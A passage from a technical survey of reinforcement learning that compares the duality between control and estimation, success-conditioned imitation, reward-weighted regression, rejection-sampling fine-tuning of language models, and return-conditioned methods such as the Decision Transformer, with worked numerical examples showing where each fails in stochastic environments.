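The gains are equal if there is no noise, and they converge as λ approaches zero. As λ shrinks, the posterior spreads over a wider range of corrections. Only its average is useful in that limit, because a driver who sampled from the posterior would steer wildly.

### What the duality with Kalman filtering claims

A *Kalman filter* estimates the state of a linear system from noisy measurements and tracks the variance of its estimate. Kalman noticed that this variance follows the same equation as the cost coefficient c, with time reversed. The cost of being off-centre takes the place of the noise that moves the system, and the cost of control takes the place of the measurement noise. Todorov's (2014) course notes show the two equations side by side. The formula for the control gain contains no noise term. According to the notes, this form of the duality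 between estimation and control doesn't extend beyond the linear-quadratic-Gaussian case.

Todorov had already proposed a form that does extend, in *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008). It replaces the Kalman filter with the *information filter*, which tracks the inverse of the variance. The first recursion above is such a filter for the vehicle, with the coefficient c as the inverse variance. Each measurement adds 1 to c, and the noise that moves the state has variance 1/r. This noise takes the place of the driver's control, so a smaller penalty on control corresponds to stronger noise. The recursion doesn't include the vehicle's real disturbance, v.

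The duality therefore doesn't imply that conditioning a noisy system on success gives the optimal controller. Such conditioning gives the second recursion, which treats the real noise as a second source of control. The two approaches agree in the special case of KL control, where r = 1/(λv). There one conditions the *uncontrolled* vehicle, so the noise serves as the control and enters only once. With r = λ = v = 1, conditioning moves the average of x' to half the original distance, as the optimal correction would.

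Todorov extends the duality to nonlinear, discrete and deterministic systems by relating exponentiated costs to probabilities, but only for linearly solvable problems. Control problems in general form a larger class than estimation problems. The linear case does not require probability. *From the Linear Quadratic Regulator (LQR) to the (Deterministic) Kalman Filter* (Bamieh, 2026) derives the filter by finding the trajectory that explains the measurements with the smallest total squared disturbance and measurement error.

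### The exact cases side by side

| Case | What coincides | Condition that does the work | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP, marginal MAP or planning inference, deterministic dynamics | Plan and value | Each action has one outcome, and the start is known | Chance, which makes MAP score a single outcome and marginal MAP ignore what the agent will see |
| Marginal inference, deterministic dynamics | Policy and value for return plus causal entropy | Conditioning cannot change the dynamics | Chance; for plain return, also a small λ |
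| Marginal inference, deterministic dynamics, all-or-nothing goal | A policy that always reaches the goal | Conditioning removes every dead end | Chance or graded rewards |
| Planning inference as λ → 0 | Policy and value | False odds become infinitely expensive, while the policy is still a maximum | A λ too large for the problem, unless returns take only two values |
| KL control | Trajectories, policy and value | The agent sets the transitions and pays exactly the KL divergence | Luck it cannot influence, or any other cost of control |
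| Toussaint and Storkey's random stopping time | Policy and value | One faithful label, and a search over policies | Stopping after one round of conditioning |
| Linear-quadratic control, average posterior action | Gain | No noise, or λ → 0 | Noise at any fixed λ |

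## Imitating successes once and repeatedly

Toussaint and Storkey's random-stopping method reaches the best policy by conditioning on success repeatedly. People who train on successes often stop after one round or a few, and they usually label success only at the end of a long episode. This raises the questions of how much a single round achieves over many steps and what repeated rounds lead to.

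### The success-conditioned policy over many steps

Russo considers episodes that end in success or failure, with no reward before the end. Q(s, a) and V(s), computed for the behaviour policy, are then chances of eventual success, and the one-step rule holds at every state:

π+(a | s) = π0(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Each Q now covers everything that happens later in the episode, but applying the rule doesn't require computing Q or V. It is enough to collect episodes, discard the failures, and train a model to predict each remaining action from the state in which the agent took it. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the best predictor is π+.

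The analysis assumes that success is possible from every state where the agent still has a choice, and that all the episodes came from a single behaviour policy that depends only on the current state. If the episodes came from several policies, the state must include the history of the episode so far, so that the mixture can be treated as one policy. The faithful label extends the analysis to returns between 0 and 1.

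### What a single update optimizes

A *trust-region* method improves a policy by maximizing an estimate of the gain, while limiting how far the new policy may move from the old one. The limit is necessary because the estimate is accurate only near the old policy. The usual estimate is

L(π) = sum over s of d(s) × [average of Q(s, a) − V(s) when π chooses a]

where d(s) is the average number of visits to s per episode under π0. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the *advantage* of the action. L is only an estimate because it counts the old policy's visits, and the new policy may go elsewhere.

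Russo proves that π+ solves a problem of this kind exactly. It maximizes L among all policies that satisfy

sum over s of d+(s) × χ²(π ‖ π0) ≤ sum over s of d+(s) × action-influence(s)

Here d+(s) is the average number of visits to s per *successful* episode. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence at a state is

χ²(π ‖ π0) = sum over a of π0(a | s) × (π(a | s) / π0(a | s) − 1)²

In most trust-region methods, the user chooses how far the policy may move. Here the behaviour policy sets the limit through its action-influence, the squared relative spread of its success rates. Russo also proves that three quantities are equal at every state:

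relative improvement = χ²(π+ ‖ π0) = action-influence

The relative improvement is the gain from using π+ for one step and then going back to π0, divided by V(s).

The proof is short. Write A for the advantage. The formula for π+ rearranges to

π+ / π0 − 1 = A / V

If we square both sides and average over π0, the left side becomes the χ² divergence and the right side becomes the action-influence. The average advantage under π+ is E[(1 + A/V) × A], where the expectation is also over π0. Because A averages to zero under π0, this equals E[A²]/V. Dividing by V gives the action-influence again.

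For the trust-region result, Russo uses the fact that d+(s) equals d(s) × V(s) / P(success) to rewrite L as

L(π) = P(success) × sum over s of d+(s) × E[(π/π0 − 1) × A/V]

The constraint keeps the root mean square of the first factor in the average no larger than that of the second. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average product is then largest when the two factors are equal, and π+ makes them equal.

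In the gamble used as the running example, π+/π0 − 1 is 1/11 for the safe action and −1/11 for the risky one. The χ² divergence is therefore 1/121, or about 0.8%, which is also the relative gain in expected return.

The version with a visible fork illustrates the theorem over two steps. The action-influence is 1/121 at the start and 1 at the fork, where one branch always succeeds and the other never does. The fork appears in 5/11 of the successful episodes, so the estimated improvement is 1/121 + 5/11, or 46%. The true improvement is only 42%, from 0.55 to 0.782, because the new policy goes to the fork slightly less often than the old one.

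The estimate can be too high, as here, but the new policy cannot be worse than the old one. Using π+ for one step never lowers the chance of success from any state, and continuing to use it at every later step never lowers it below that one-step result. At each state, the full relative improvement is therefore at least the action-influence.

### A cautious kind of step

The χ² limit allows the new policy to drop actions that the old one took, unlike the limit in Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. TRPO limits KL(π0 ‖ π), which is infinite if the new policy drops such an action. Moving from an even split to "always safe", for example, has a χ² divergence of only 1.

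A χ² limit is much stricter about rare actions than a limit on KL(π ‖ π0). If π0 takes an action one time in a million, a χ² limit of 1 lets the new policy take that action at most 0.1% of the time, while a KL limit of 1 would allow 9.5%. Russo concludes that success conditioning fails by changing the policy too little, as in the example of the two nearly equal arms.

A developer can therefore estimate the improvement before running the new policy, because the χ² divergence requires only the action probabilities of the two policies at states along successful episodes. The estimate assumes that the trained model is close to the exact π+, since a badly trained model can also be far from π0. It also assumes a good success label. When only a payoff of 1 counts as success in the gamble, the expected return falls from 0.55 to 0.5 even though the divergence is 1.

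### True odds for actions, lucky states in the records

Conditioning on a result at the end of a long episode might seem to reward lucky transitions all along the way. But the success rate of an action is

Q(s, a) = sum over s' of p(s' | s, a) × V(s')

An action's success rate is an average under the true dynamics, so a lucky transition raises it only in proportion to how often that transition occurs, which isn't the case with exponential labels.

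Favourable states are nevertheless more common in the successful records than they will be under the new policy. In the coin-toss version of the gamble, the behaviour policy reaches the winning state in 25% of its episodes. That state appears in 45.5% of the successes, but an agent that follows π+ reaches it only 22.7% of the time. The agent reaches the losing state equally often, though that state never appears in the successes.

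The action probabilities in π+ are still sound, but forecasts of where the agent will end up or how well it will do should come from running the new policy or from the true dynamics.

### Repetition as expectation-maximization

Repeating the update means collecting new episodes with the new policy and conditioning on success again. This procedure is expectation-maximization, as in Toussaint and Storkey's method, with the trajectory as the hidden variable and success as the only observation.

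Jensen's inequality shows why a round cannot do harm:

log P(success | π) − log P(success | πk) ≥ E[sum over steps of log( π(a | s) / πk(a | s) )]

where πk is the current policy and the average is over its successful trajectories. Fitting the new policy maximizes the right side. Since the right side is zero when π equals πk, its maximum is at least zero. The dynamics cancel out of the ratio, as they did in Levine's variational derivation. The successful trajectories contain lucky transitions, but the fit changes only the action probabilities and leaves the luck behind.

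Dayan and Hinton made this connection in 1997 for Hinton's relative payoff procedure. Peters and Schaal generalized their framework in *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007). They wanted robots to learn from immediate rewards, but existing algorithms were too slow or required trying random policies that a physical robot could not carry out. *Reward-weighted regression*, the return-weighted refitting described earlier, needs no success labels. In the gamble, it counts each safe episode as 0.6 of a success. On average, this produces the same policy as a faithful label, without the extra noise. According to Štrupl and colleagues, later researchers extended the method to whole episodes, old data and deep neural networks.

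Russo also links repetition to ordinary reinforcement learning. If a developer takes only one small training step on the successes before collecting new ones, that step points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that increases the expected return directly. Conditioning differs from maximizing when the developer keeps training on the same successes, because the model then moves toward π+, which usually has a lower expected return than the best policy.

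### Where repetition ends up

Expectation-maximization guarantees that each round is at least as good as the last, but in general it can get stuck at a poor solution. Štrupl and colleagues proved that reward-weighted regression does not get stuck if the updates are exact, all rewards are positive, and the first policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

In their argument, the values rise with every round and have an upper limit, so they converge. Once they have nearly converged, the probability of any action with a lower Q than the best one falls relative to the best action's probability by at least a fixed factor in every round, so it shrinks towards zero. The limiting policy therefore takes only actions that are best given its own values, which is Bellman's condition for an optimal policy.

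They also ran the update on a small four-room grid, starting from 100 random policies, and it converged smoothly to the optimum. They calculated Q from the known dynamics, so the test supports the formula but provides little evidence about learning from limited data.

Brun and Sun (October 2026) prove convergence without requiring the first policy to try every action. The limit is then the best policy among those that use only actions the first policy sometimes takes.

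### How many updates it takes

For a single decision, the policy after k updates has a simple form:

πk(a) is proportional to π0(a) × Q(a)^k

On the two arms that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, each update multiplies the odds in favour of the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.0202. Starting from even odds, the policy picks the better arm 99% of the time when the odds reach 99 to 1:

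k = log 99 / log 1.0202 ≈ 229.8

So the better arm takes 230 updates to reach a 99% share. After 50, its share is only 73%. The running gamble takes 26 updates to reach 99% on the safe action, because its actions' success rates differ more.

Brun and Sun give a general guarantee for single decisions. The expected return is within ε of the best after at most

log( (1 − D) / (D × ε) ) / log E

updates, where D is the first policy's probability of taking a best action and E is the ratio of the best expected return to the second best. For the two arms, 99% on the better arm means an error of 0.0001. The guarantee gives 461 updates, about twice the true number.

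For longer problems with discounted rewards, the guaranteed bound on the number of updates needed to reach an error of ε grows as (1/ε)^p, and p can be large. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a first policy whose best action is worth at least half the maximum in every state, p is about 66 even at the most favourable setting of the formula. For an error of 0.1, the bound is then more than 10^66 updates. Standard planning methods need a number of updates proportional to log(1/ε).

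Brun and Sun stress that these are upper limits and that typical problems may converge much faster. The fork version of the gamble takes 11 updates to reach 99% on the risky action. Still, having many steps does slow convergence somewhat. An action that succeeds only when followed by skilled play loses probability at first, as the risky action does in the fork version, and later rounds have to restore it.

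Someone who knew the success rates exactly could choose the better arm in one step. Brun and Sun see some advantage in the slower method of repeated imitation, because the policy keeps trying every action it started with, so its own episodes continue to supply the data for estimating Q.

### What repetition cannot recover

Actions that the first policy never takes stay excluded, and better actions that it rarely takes need more updates to become common. If the first policy picked the better arm one time in a million, it would take 921 updates instead of 230 for the policy to pick that arm 99% of the time.

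Limited data can also remove actions that the first policy did take. Suppose a developer runs 100 episodes per round on the two arms and sets the next policy to each arm's share of the successes. With about 50 successes per round, chance shifts the shares by around seven percentage points, while the real advantage shifts them by at most half a point. If an arm has no successes in a round, the policy never takes it again. A standard approximation from population genetics, which uses the same arithmetic for two competing gene variants, gives a 27% chance that the policy settles permanently on the worse arm. With 1,000 episodes per round, the chance falls to about 1 in 20,000. Russo similarly notes that success conditioning has no forced exploration, so progress could stall at a poor policy.

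Training on several goals at once can invalidate the guarantee even with unlimited data. Some methods label each episode with whatever goal it happened to reach, then train a policy to choose actions for a requested goal. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is equivalent to averaging the policies for all the goals, then reweighting the average by each goal's Q. The reweighting improves the policy, but the averaging can worsen it by more.

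Suppose a robot can push an object left or right, but the object goes the wrong way 10% of the time. The robot always pushes in the requested direction, so it succeeds 90% of the time. Pooling the episodes for both goals gives an even mix of left and right pushes. Among the episodes where the object went left, 90% contain a left push, so the retrained robot pushes left for the goal "left" only 90% of the time, and its success rate falls to 82%. In an example from Eysenbach and colleagues, one round lowers the reward by 13%, and they prove that in some problems every further round lowers it again. The guarantee holds again when the data for each goal come only from attempts at that goal.

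### Linear and exponential weights

Many descendants of reward-weighted regression weight actions by an exponential of the return instead of the return itself. As with other transformations of the reward, the effect depends on whether these methods take the exponential before or after averaging over chance. Repetition leads to the policy with the highest expected exponential utility if they take the exponential of each sampled return, but to the policy with the highest expected return if they take the exponential of an estimate of the expected return.

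The table gives the probability of the risky action in the running gamble, starting from an even split, with λ = 5.

| Updates | Weight: return | Weight: exponential of sampled return | Weight: exponential of expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 78.8% | 37.8% |
| 5 | 28.7% | 99.9% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 13.9% | over 99.9% | 0.7% |

The policy approaches "always safe" with linear weights, but ends up always gambling when the weights are exponentials of sampled returns, as in posterior policy iteration. In this example, lowering λ below about 0.82 restores "always safe" as the limit, but at λ = 0.5 the safe action would take 241 updates to reach 99% probability.

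*Mismatched No More* (2021) makes the same criticism of VMBPO, an existing algorithm that maximizes the expected exponentiated return. *Particle Value Functions* (2017) says that risk-seeking may help in deterministic environments, where an agent can repeat a good trajectory exactly, but that it need not improve the expected return in general.

### Fine-tuning language models on their successes

*Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* trains a language model on only its own answers that pass a test. Russo describes it as a core part of how developers refine models after initial training on text. He cites the Llama models and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1's developers reported in 2025 that they used it to stabilize reinforcement learning.

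Transitions in text generation are deterministic, so if the test is deterministic too, each complete answer either always passes or always fails. Exact conditioning would remove every failing answer. The method is therefore not conservative on a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, because after one update the model would solve it every time.

Developers, however, want the model to do well on prompts it hasn't seen. For that purpose, the model learns something closer to a way of working, and the chance comes from which prompt it gets next. Suppose a model reasons carefully 10% of the time and is then always right, and otherwise guesses among four options. Its success rate is 32.5%. Careful reasoning makes up 31% of the successes, and the rest are lucky guesses. If the model carries these proportions over to new questions, its success rate rises to 48%. Each further round multiplies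 the odds of careful reasoning by four, so its share exceeds 99% after five rounds in total. Lucky guesses slow this shift but don't reverse it, because guessing succeeds less often than careful reasoning.

The choice of weights matters when rewards aren't just pass or fail. *Follow the Winners* (2026) studies fine-tuning without a critic, the network that many reinforcement learning methods train to estimate values. It calculates each method's *risk offset*, the difference between the value the method's weights assign to a random return and the return's true mean. In the cases the paper considers, the offset is exactly zero for GRPO, which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. Exponential weights depend on the size of the reward, while rank-based methods depend only on the order of the returns.

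Ignoring the size of returns causes a different problem. For DPO, which trains on pairs of answers where one is preferred, *Follow the Winners* derives a utility equal to the chance of beating a randomly drawn earlier return, with ties counting half. In the running gamble with an even split, the safe action and the risky action both score 0.5. They would still both score 0.5 if the safe action paid 0.9 or 0.1 instead of 0.6. This problem disappears when there are only two possible returns, such as pass or fail.

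Deterministic transitions also make it easier to tell whether training has worked. Russo shows that the trained model's success rate differs from that of π+ by at most

√(M × excess loss / 2)

The excess loss is how much worse the model predicts the actions in a successful episode than π+ does, summed over the episode. M is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often π+ visits a state to how often the successful episodes do. (The paper's main text inverts this ratio, but the proof uses it in this form.) For text generation M is 1. Even then, the guarantee is weak unless the excess loss is very small. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, an excess loss of 0.00002 per token still allows a difference of 10 percentage points.

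With tools, M can be larger than 1, because a search engine, a website or a program may respond differently each time. Suppose a model can answer from memory, which is right 60% of the time, or call a search tool that works half the time. After a failed search, it is equally likely to search once more or make up a wrong answer. A failed first search appears in only 20% of the successful tool episodes, but the new policy will face one in half of its tool episodes. M is therefore 2.5, and the same loss now allows a difference of 16 points. Those few successful episodes all contain a second search, so they show the correct response to a failed one, but the model has fewer examples of the situation in which it most needs them.

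The guarantee covers only the model's own actions, so the model should be trained only on those actions. A developer who also trained it to predict the tool's responses in successful episodes would teach it that a first search works 80% of the time, when it actually works 50% of the time.

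## Return-conditioned policies and the confusion of luck with skill

Repeatedly conditioning on success leads to the best available policy when the definition of success is faithful and stays fixed. Return-conditioned models have no fixed definition of success. They learn from every episode which actions preceded which returns, and the user chooses a return only when running the model. They can therefore learn from failures, since a failed episode is a correct example of how to get a low return. But the policy then depends on which return the user requests, and a high return in the training data may have come from luck.

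### Training and running the models

An ordinary value function takes an action and predicts a return, whereas the *behaviour function* in Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning (UDRL) takes a desired return and predicts an action. In *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) give the agent a desired return and the number of steps in which to collect it. To make a training example, they pick a step from a past episode and add up the rewards from there to the end. The network learns to predict the action taken at that step from the state, this total and the number of steps left. When the agent runs, the program subtracts each reward from the desired return and counts down the steps.

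UDRL also collects its own data. It stores only the best episodes so far and draws each new desired return from the range between the average return of the top episodes and one standard deviation above it. In the gamble example, the store would soon contain only winning tosses. Every desired return would then be 1, and the network would learn to take the risky action every time, for an average of 0.5. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing commands for evaluation assumes the agent can repeat past returns with high probability, which isn't true of every stochastic environment.

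*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to a fixed set of recorded episodes. It turns each step into three tokens: the return still to come, the state and the action. A network of the kind used for language models predicts the next action from the most recent steps. At run time, the return token starts at the user's target and falls by each reward received.

According to the paper's abstract, the model "simply outputs the optimal actions". In Chen and colleagues' tests on nine sets of simulated locomotion data, where an expert scores 100, it averaged 74.7. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading method that deliberately biases its estimates of action values downward, averaged 63.9, and plain imitation averaged 46.4. The model was competitive with CQL on three of four Atari games and far behind on the fourth. But chance plays little part in these environments,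 so the results are weak evidence of whether the model can distinguish luck from skill.

### What unlimited data would teach

Training minimizes the average of −log π(a | s, g), where g is the return that followed. For each combination of state and return, this average is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the proportions of actions in the records. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the model therefore learns P(a | s, g), and Bayes' rule gives

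π(a | s, g) = π0(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

P(g | s, a) is the chance that the behaviour policy collects a return of exactly g after taking action a in state s. Conditioning on g gives the success-conditioned policy again, with success defined as a return of exactly g. For UDRL the state also includes the number of steps left, and for the Decision Transformer it includes the recent history.

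In the running gamble, a target of 0.6 always produces the safe action. A target of 1 or 0 always produces the risky action, because only that action yields either return. A target of 0.55, the average return in the data, matches no episode, so the formula is undefined and the network's output depends on how it interpolates.

A lower target can also lead to more gambling. Suppose the agent faces this choice twice, and the behaviour policy again chooses each action with equal probability. Only two safe actions add up to 1.2, so a target of 1.2 makes the agent play safe both times and guarantees that return, which is the highest expected return possible. A total of exactly 1 requires one win and one loss, so a target of 1 makes the agent gamble both times, and it hits the target only half the time.

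A target of 2 causes a different problem if the agent loses the first toss. The program still has a target of 2 with one gamble left, which no episode in the data has achieved.

### The gambling environment

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a one-step environment with three actions to show that more data doesn't solve the problem. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles that have a negative average reward. The behaviour policy takes each action a third of the time.

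One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so its other outcomes average −6. The other gamble never pays exactly 1. Among the episodes that return 1, the sure action therefore appears twice as often as the gamble, and a model conditioned on a return of 1 earns

1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 ≈ −0.17

Losing gambles never have a return of 1 in the records, so conditioning on a return of 1 excludes them. The user asks for a return of 1, which the agent could guarantee, but gets −0.17 on average.

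The model still ranks these two actions correctly. The gamble keeps its original share of a third, while the sure action's share doubles from a third to two thirds. The model also improves on its data, since the behaviour policy averages less than −0.5. But conditioning once leaves too much probability on the gamble, as with the two nearly equal arms. A target of 1 in the running gamble is worse, because it removes the better action entirely.

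Paster and colleagues trained models on this environment and two harder ones: Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The table shows each method's best average return, where 1 is the highest possible.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 |
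| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The gambling score varied widely across three training runs (standard deviation 0.24), so it is consistent with the calculated −0.17. The Decision Transformer beat CQL at Connect Four, which shows that chance isn't the only factor in which method does better. But it fell short of the optimum on all three tasks, while a version that Paster and colleagues conditioned on a quantity unaffected by luck scored between 0.81 and 1.

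### How little chance is little enough

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove a guarantee for environments that are almost deterministic. Episodes last H steps, and each reward is between 0 and 1. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- *Return coverage*: from every starting state, at least a fraction α of the behaviour policy's episodes have exactly the target return.
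- *Near determinism*: every action has a usual next state and reward, and the environment departs from them with probability at most ε.
- *Consistency*: the target falls by each reward received.

With unlimited data, the return-conditioned policy then satisfies

average target − expected return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

The 1/α term comes from the fraction of successful episodes that could be due to luck. The chance that an episode contains an unusual transition is at most εH. Even if every such episode reached the target, they would make up at most εH/α of the episodes that did. A policy that imitates a lucky episode can lose at most H, the largest possible return, so the loss is at most about εH²/α. The same amount of randomness can therefore do more damage when the target is rarer.

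If the environment is deterministic, ε is zero, and the policy is optimal as long as the target is the highest achievable return and some episodes in the data reach it. The guarantee weakens quickly with even a little randomness. For episodes of 100 steps and a target that 10% of the episodes reach, the bound on the shortfall is 120,000 × ε. If one transition in a thousand is unusual, the bound is 120, which guarantees nothing because the maximum return is 100. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 10, no more than one transition in 12,000 could be unusual.

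Real losses may be much smaller than the bound, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples where it is tight up to a constant factor. In one, the first action always gives a reward of 1 − ε, while the second gives 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. A target of 1 makes the agent take the second action every time, as in the running example. Lowering the target to 1 − ε solves the problem.

Their third example has no such solution. The good action pays 1 with probability 1 − ε and otherwise 0, and the bad action pays 1 with probability ε and otherwise 0. The behaviour policy takes the good action with probability only ε. The only possible returns are 0 and 1. For a target of 1, the weights of the two actions are

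good: ε × (1 − ε)

bad: (1 − ε) × ε

These are equal, so the policy takes each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average, whatever ε is. With ε = 0.1, always taking the good action would earn 0.9. With a target of 0, the policy would take the bad action about 99% of the time and earn 0.11.

No target gives a good policy here because the good action's higher success rate only offsets how rarely the behaviour policy takes it. As in the gambling environment, the records still contain the right ranking. Dividing each action's share after conditioning on success by its prior share shows that the good action became five times as common, while the bad one became less common. If the agent could collect new data with its improved policy, conditioning again would raise the good action's share from 50% to 90%, but training on a fixed set of records rules this out.

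### A shortage of data without any chance

Return conditioning can also fail in a deterministic environment if high returns are rare in the records. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the agent first chooses between two branches. In the good branch, one action gives a reward of 1 at every step, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10% of the time. In the bad branch, the rewarded action gives 0.5, but the behaviour policy takes it half the time. In either branch, taking the other action permanently ends the rewards.

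To collect a return of k in the good branch, the behaviour policy has to take the rewarded action k times in a row, with a probability proportional to 0.1^k. In the bad branch it needs twice as many rewarded actions, but each is five times as likely, so the probability is proportional to 0.5^(2k), or 0.25^k. A return of 4 is therefore about 39 times as likely to come from the bad branch. A model conditioned on a return of 4 would almost always choose the bad branch, even though the good branch could yield nearly twice the return over the whole episode.

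Returns above H/2 are the only ones that must come from the good branch, and the chance of seeing one in an episode is at most 10^(−H/2). For a task of H = 20 steps, that is at most one episode in 10 billion. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the number of episodes needed to learn to prefer the good branch grows exponentially with the length of the task.

A method that estimates action values avoids this problem because it learns from single steps. Once the data include one step in which the action in the good branch gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in the same state, the method can compute the return from repeating that action. If the behaviour policy chooses the branches with equal probability, 60 episodes have about a 95% chance of including at least one such step.

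Combining parts of different episodes in this way is called *trajectory stitching*. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning can't do it in general, even with unlimited data. They also bound the additional error from limited data. The term in the bound that depends on dataset size shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving that term takes 16 times as many episodes.

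### Where to set the bar

Developers often keep every episode above some return instead of asking for one exact return. Russo's example with a hundred actions shows what happens as that threshold rises. One action has payoffs that average 0.9 and usually fall close to that (a beta distribution with parameters 18 and 2). The other 99 average 0.5, but their payoffs cluster near 0 and 1, more strongly for some actions than for others (symmetric beta distributions with parameters between 0.3 and 0.7). The behaviour policy chooses all actions equally often.

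The table shows one round of conditioning, calculated from these distributions with the shapes of the 99 arms spread evenly over their range.

| Definition of success | Share of the good arm | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None (behaviour policy) | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful label | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Payoff above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Payoff above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A bar at 0.8 works well because the good arm clears it 92% of the time and the others only about 30% of the time. At 0.99 the good arm rarely clears the bar because its payoffs stay close to 0.9, while the most volatile of the other arms clear it about nine times as often. Conditioning starts to lower the average return once the bar passes about 0.97.

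Russo's two factors for an unfaithful label explain these results. The first is sharper separation, measured by the square root of the ratio of the bar's action-influence to the faithful label's. The second, which Russo calls *alignment*, is correlation with the true expected returns. Their product is the bar's gain as a multiple of the faithful label's. With the bar at 0.8, the square root is about 2.9 and the correlation is 0.9, so the gain is 2.6 times the faithful label's. At 0.99, the square root is nearly 6 but the correlation is about −0.18. The product is about −1, so the bar causes a loss roughly as large as the faithful label's gain.

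Checking the correlation requires estimates of each action's expected return, which return-conditioned methods are designed to avoid. One can instead try several return thresholds in the real environment. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that when a policy imitates only the top few percent of a dataset, one can find the best percentage only by running the resulting policies.

### One model for many commands

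Pooling the data for two goals made the robot that pushes objects left or right less reliable. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) shows that further rounds of training don't fix this, using a similar example that also has two goals and two actions. Each action reaches its own goal with probability 0.6 and the other goal with probability 0.4. The program commands each goal half the time, then relabels every episode with the goal it reached and retrains the model on all the episodes.

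Suppose the model starts with the optimal policy, which always takes the matching action and fulfils 60% of its commands. As with the robot, retraining copies the environment's odds into the policy, so the model now takes the matching action only 60% of the time. Its success rate falls to

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

A model that starts by choosing at random improves from 0.5 to the same 0.52. Both models stay there in further rounds, apart from random variation in the data. "Diverge" in the paper's title thus means that the method moves away from the optimal policy, although in this example the policy settles.

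Written as an update, with g for the commanded goal, one round of retraining is

new π(a | s, g) ∝ average π(a | s) × P(reach g | s, a)

The average is over all the commands that the program gave in that state, and the data for every goal also come from this mixture. In the example, the second factor favours the matching action by 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. If the program commanded only one goal and trained only on the episodes that reached it, each round would multiply the odds by 1.5, and the matching action would pass 99% after 12 rounds. With two goals, the averaging resets the odds to even before every round, so they never get past 1.5 to 1. In a deterministic environment the reset does no harm, because the wrong action never reaches the goal and a single round removes it.

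Eysenbach and colleagues point out that this averaging matters only when different goals require different actions in the same states. If the goals take the agent to separate parts of the environment, there is nothing to average. If the goals require similar actions, pooling the data can make the estimates less noisy.

Eysenbach and colleagues solve this by training a second model on the same data without the goal as an input, so that it learns the average policy. They divide the retrained policy by this average to recover the second factor in the update, then apply that factor to the old policy for each goal. In the example with two goals, the odds would then grow by a factor of 1.5 each round, as they do with one goal. In problems with many steps, the proof also requires discarding episodes that the policy for the relabelled goal would have been much more or less likely to produce, but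 they found this unnecessary in practice.

On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, their correction improved the median result by only 3%. When they changed the tasks so that some actions were much more common than others in the data, the median improvement was 149%. When they made some goals more common than others, it was 62%. They suggest that existing benchmarks may be accidentally easy for uncorrected methods because the benchmark data are evenly balanced.

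### How much noise the methods tolerate

People use these methods in environments with some randomness, often successfully. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. It studies an idealized version of UDRL with finitely many states, unlimited data and exact training. Apart from some simplifications, the Decision Transformer corresponds to one round of this procedure.

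They prove that the procedure converges to an optimal policy if the environment is deterministic. If the environment is close enough to deterministic, the policy is also close to optimal after any fixed number of rounds. In the example with two goals, if each action reaches its own goal 99% of the time, retraining lowers the success rate only from 0.99 to 0.98.

This is consistent with the third example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, where the loss stays near a half however small ε becomes. In that example, the behaviour policy changes along with the environment and takes the good action less and less often, whereas Štrupl and colleagues keep the initial policy fixed as the noise shrinks. If the behaviour policy in the example were fixed at an even split between the actions, a target of 1 would give the good action a probability of 1 − ε, and the loss would disappear as ε approached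 zero.

Their results for unlimited repetition are less complete. They prove that the procedure stays close to optimal in two special cases, one of which requires every relevant state to have a single best action. They also prove this in general for a version that mixes some random actions into every new policy. That version resembles the Online Decision Transformer, a successor to the Decision Transformer that keeps learning from its own episodes. But in some environments that are far from deterministic, an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities can cause a large jump in the success rate.

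Storing only the best episodes, as UDRL does, can help or hurt. If returns are only 0 or 1 and the training examples always run to the end of the episode, the store eventually contains only successful episodes in which the agent was commanded to succeed. The method then becomes reward-weighted regression, which converges. But if high returns are rare even under the best policy, and attempts to reach them often end badly, the few lucky attempts stay in the store and displace episodes with moderate returns that the agent could have earned reliably.

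"Optimal" in these theorems means having the highest possible chance of fulfilling commands, which isn't the same as having the highest expected return. In the running gamble, the best way to follow a command for a return of 1 is to take the risky action, since the safe action can never return 1. Even a perfectly trained agent would therefore average a return of 0.5, unless the user knew to ask for 0.6.

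## Conditioning on quantities that luck cannot change

A return depends on both the agent's choices and luck, so requesting a high return can make the agent gamble. Several methods keep the same kind of training but replace the return with a quantity that luck cannot change, such as a policy's average return.

### Goals an agent can reliably reach

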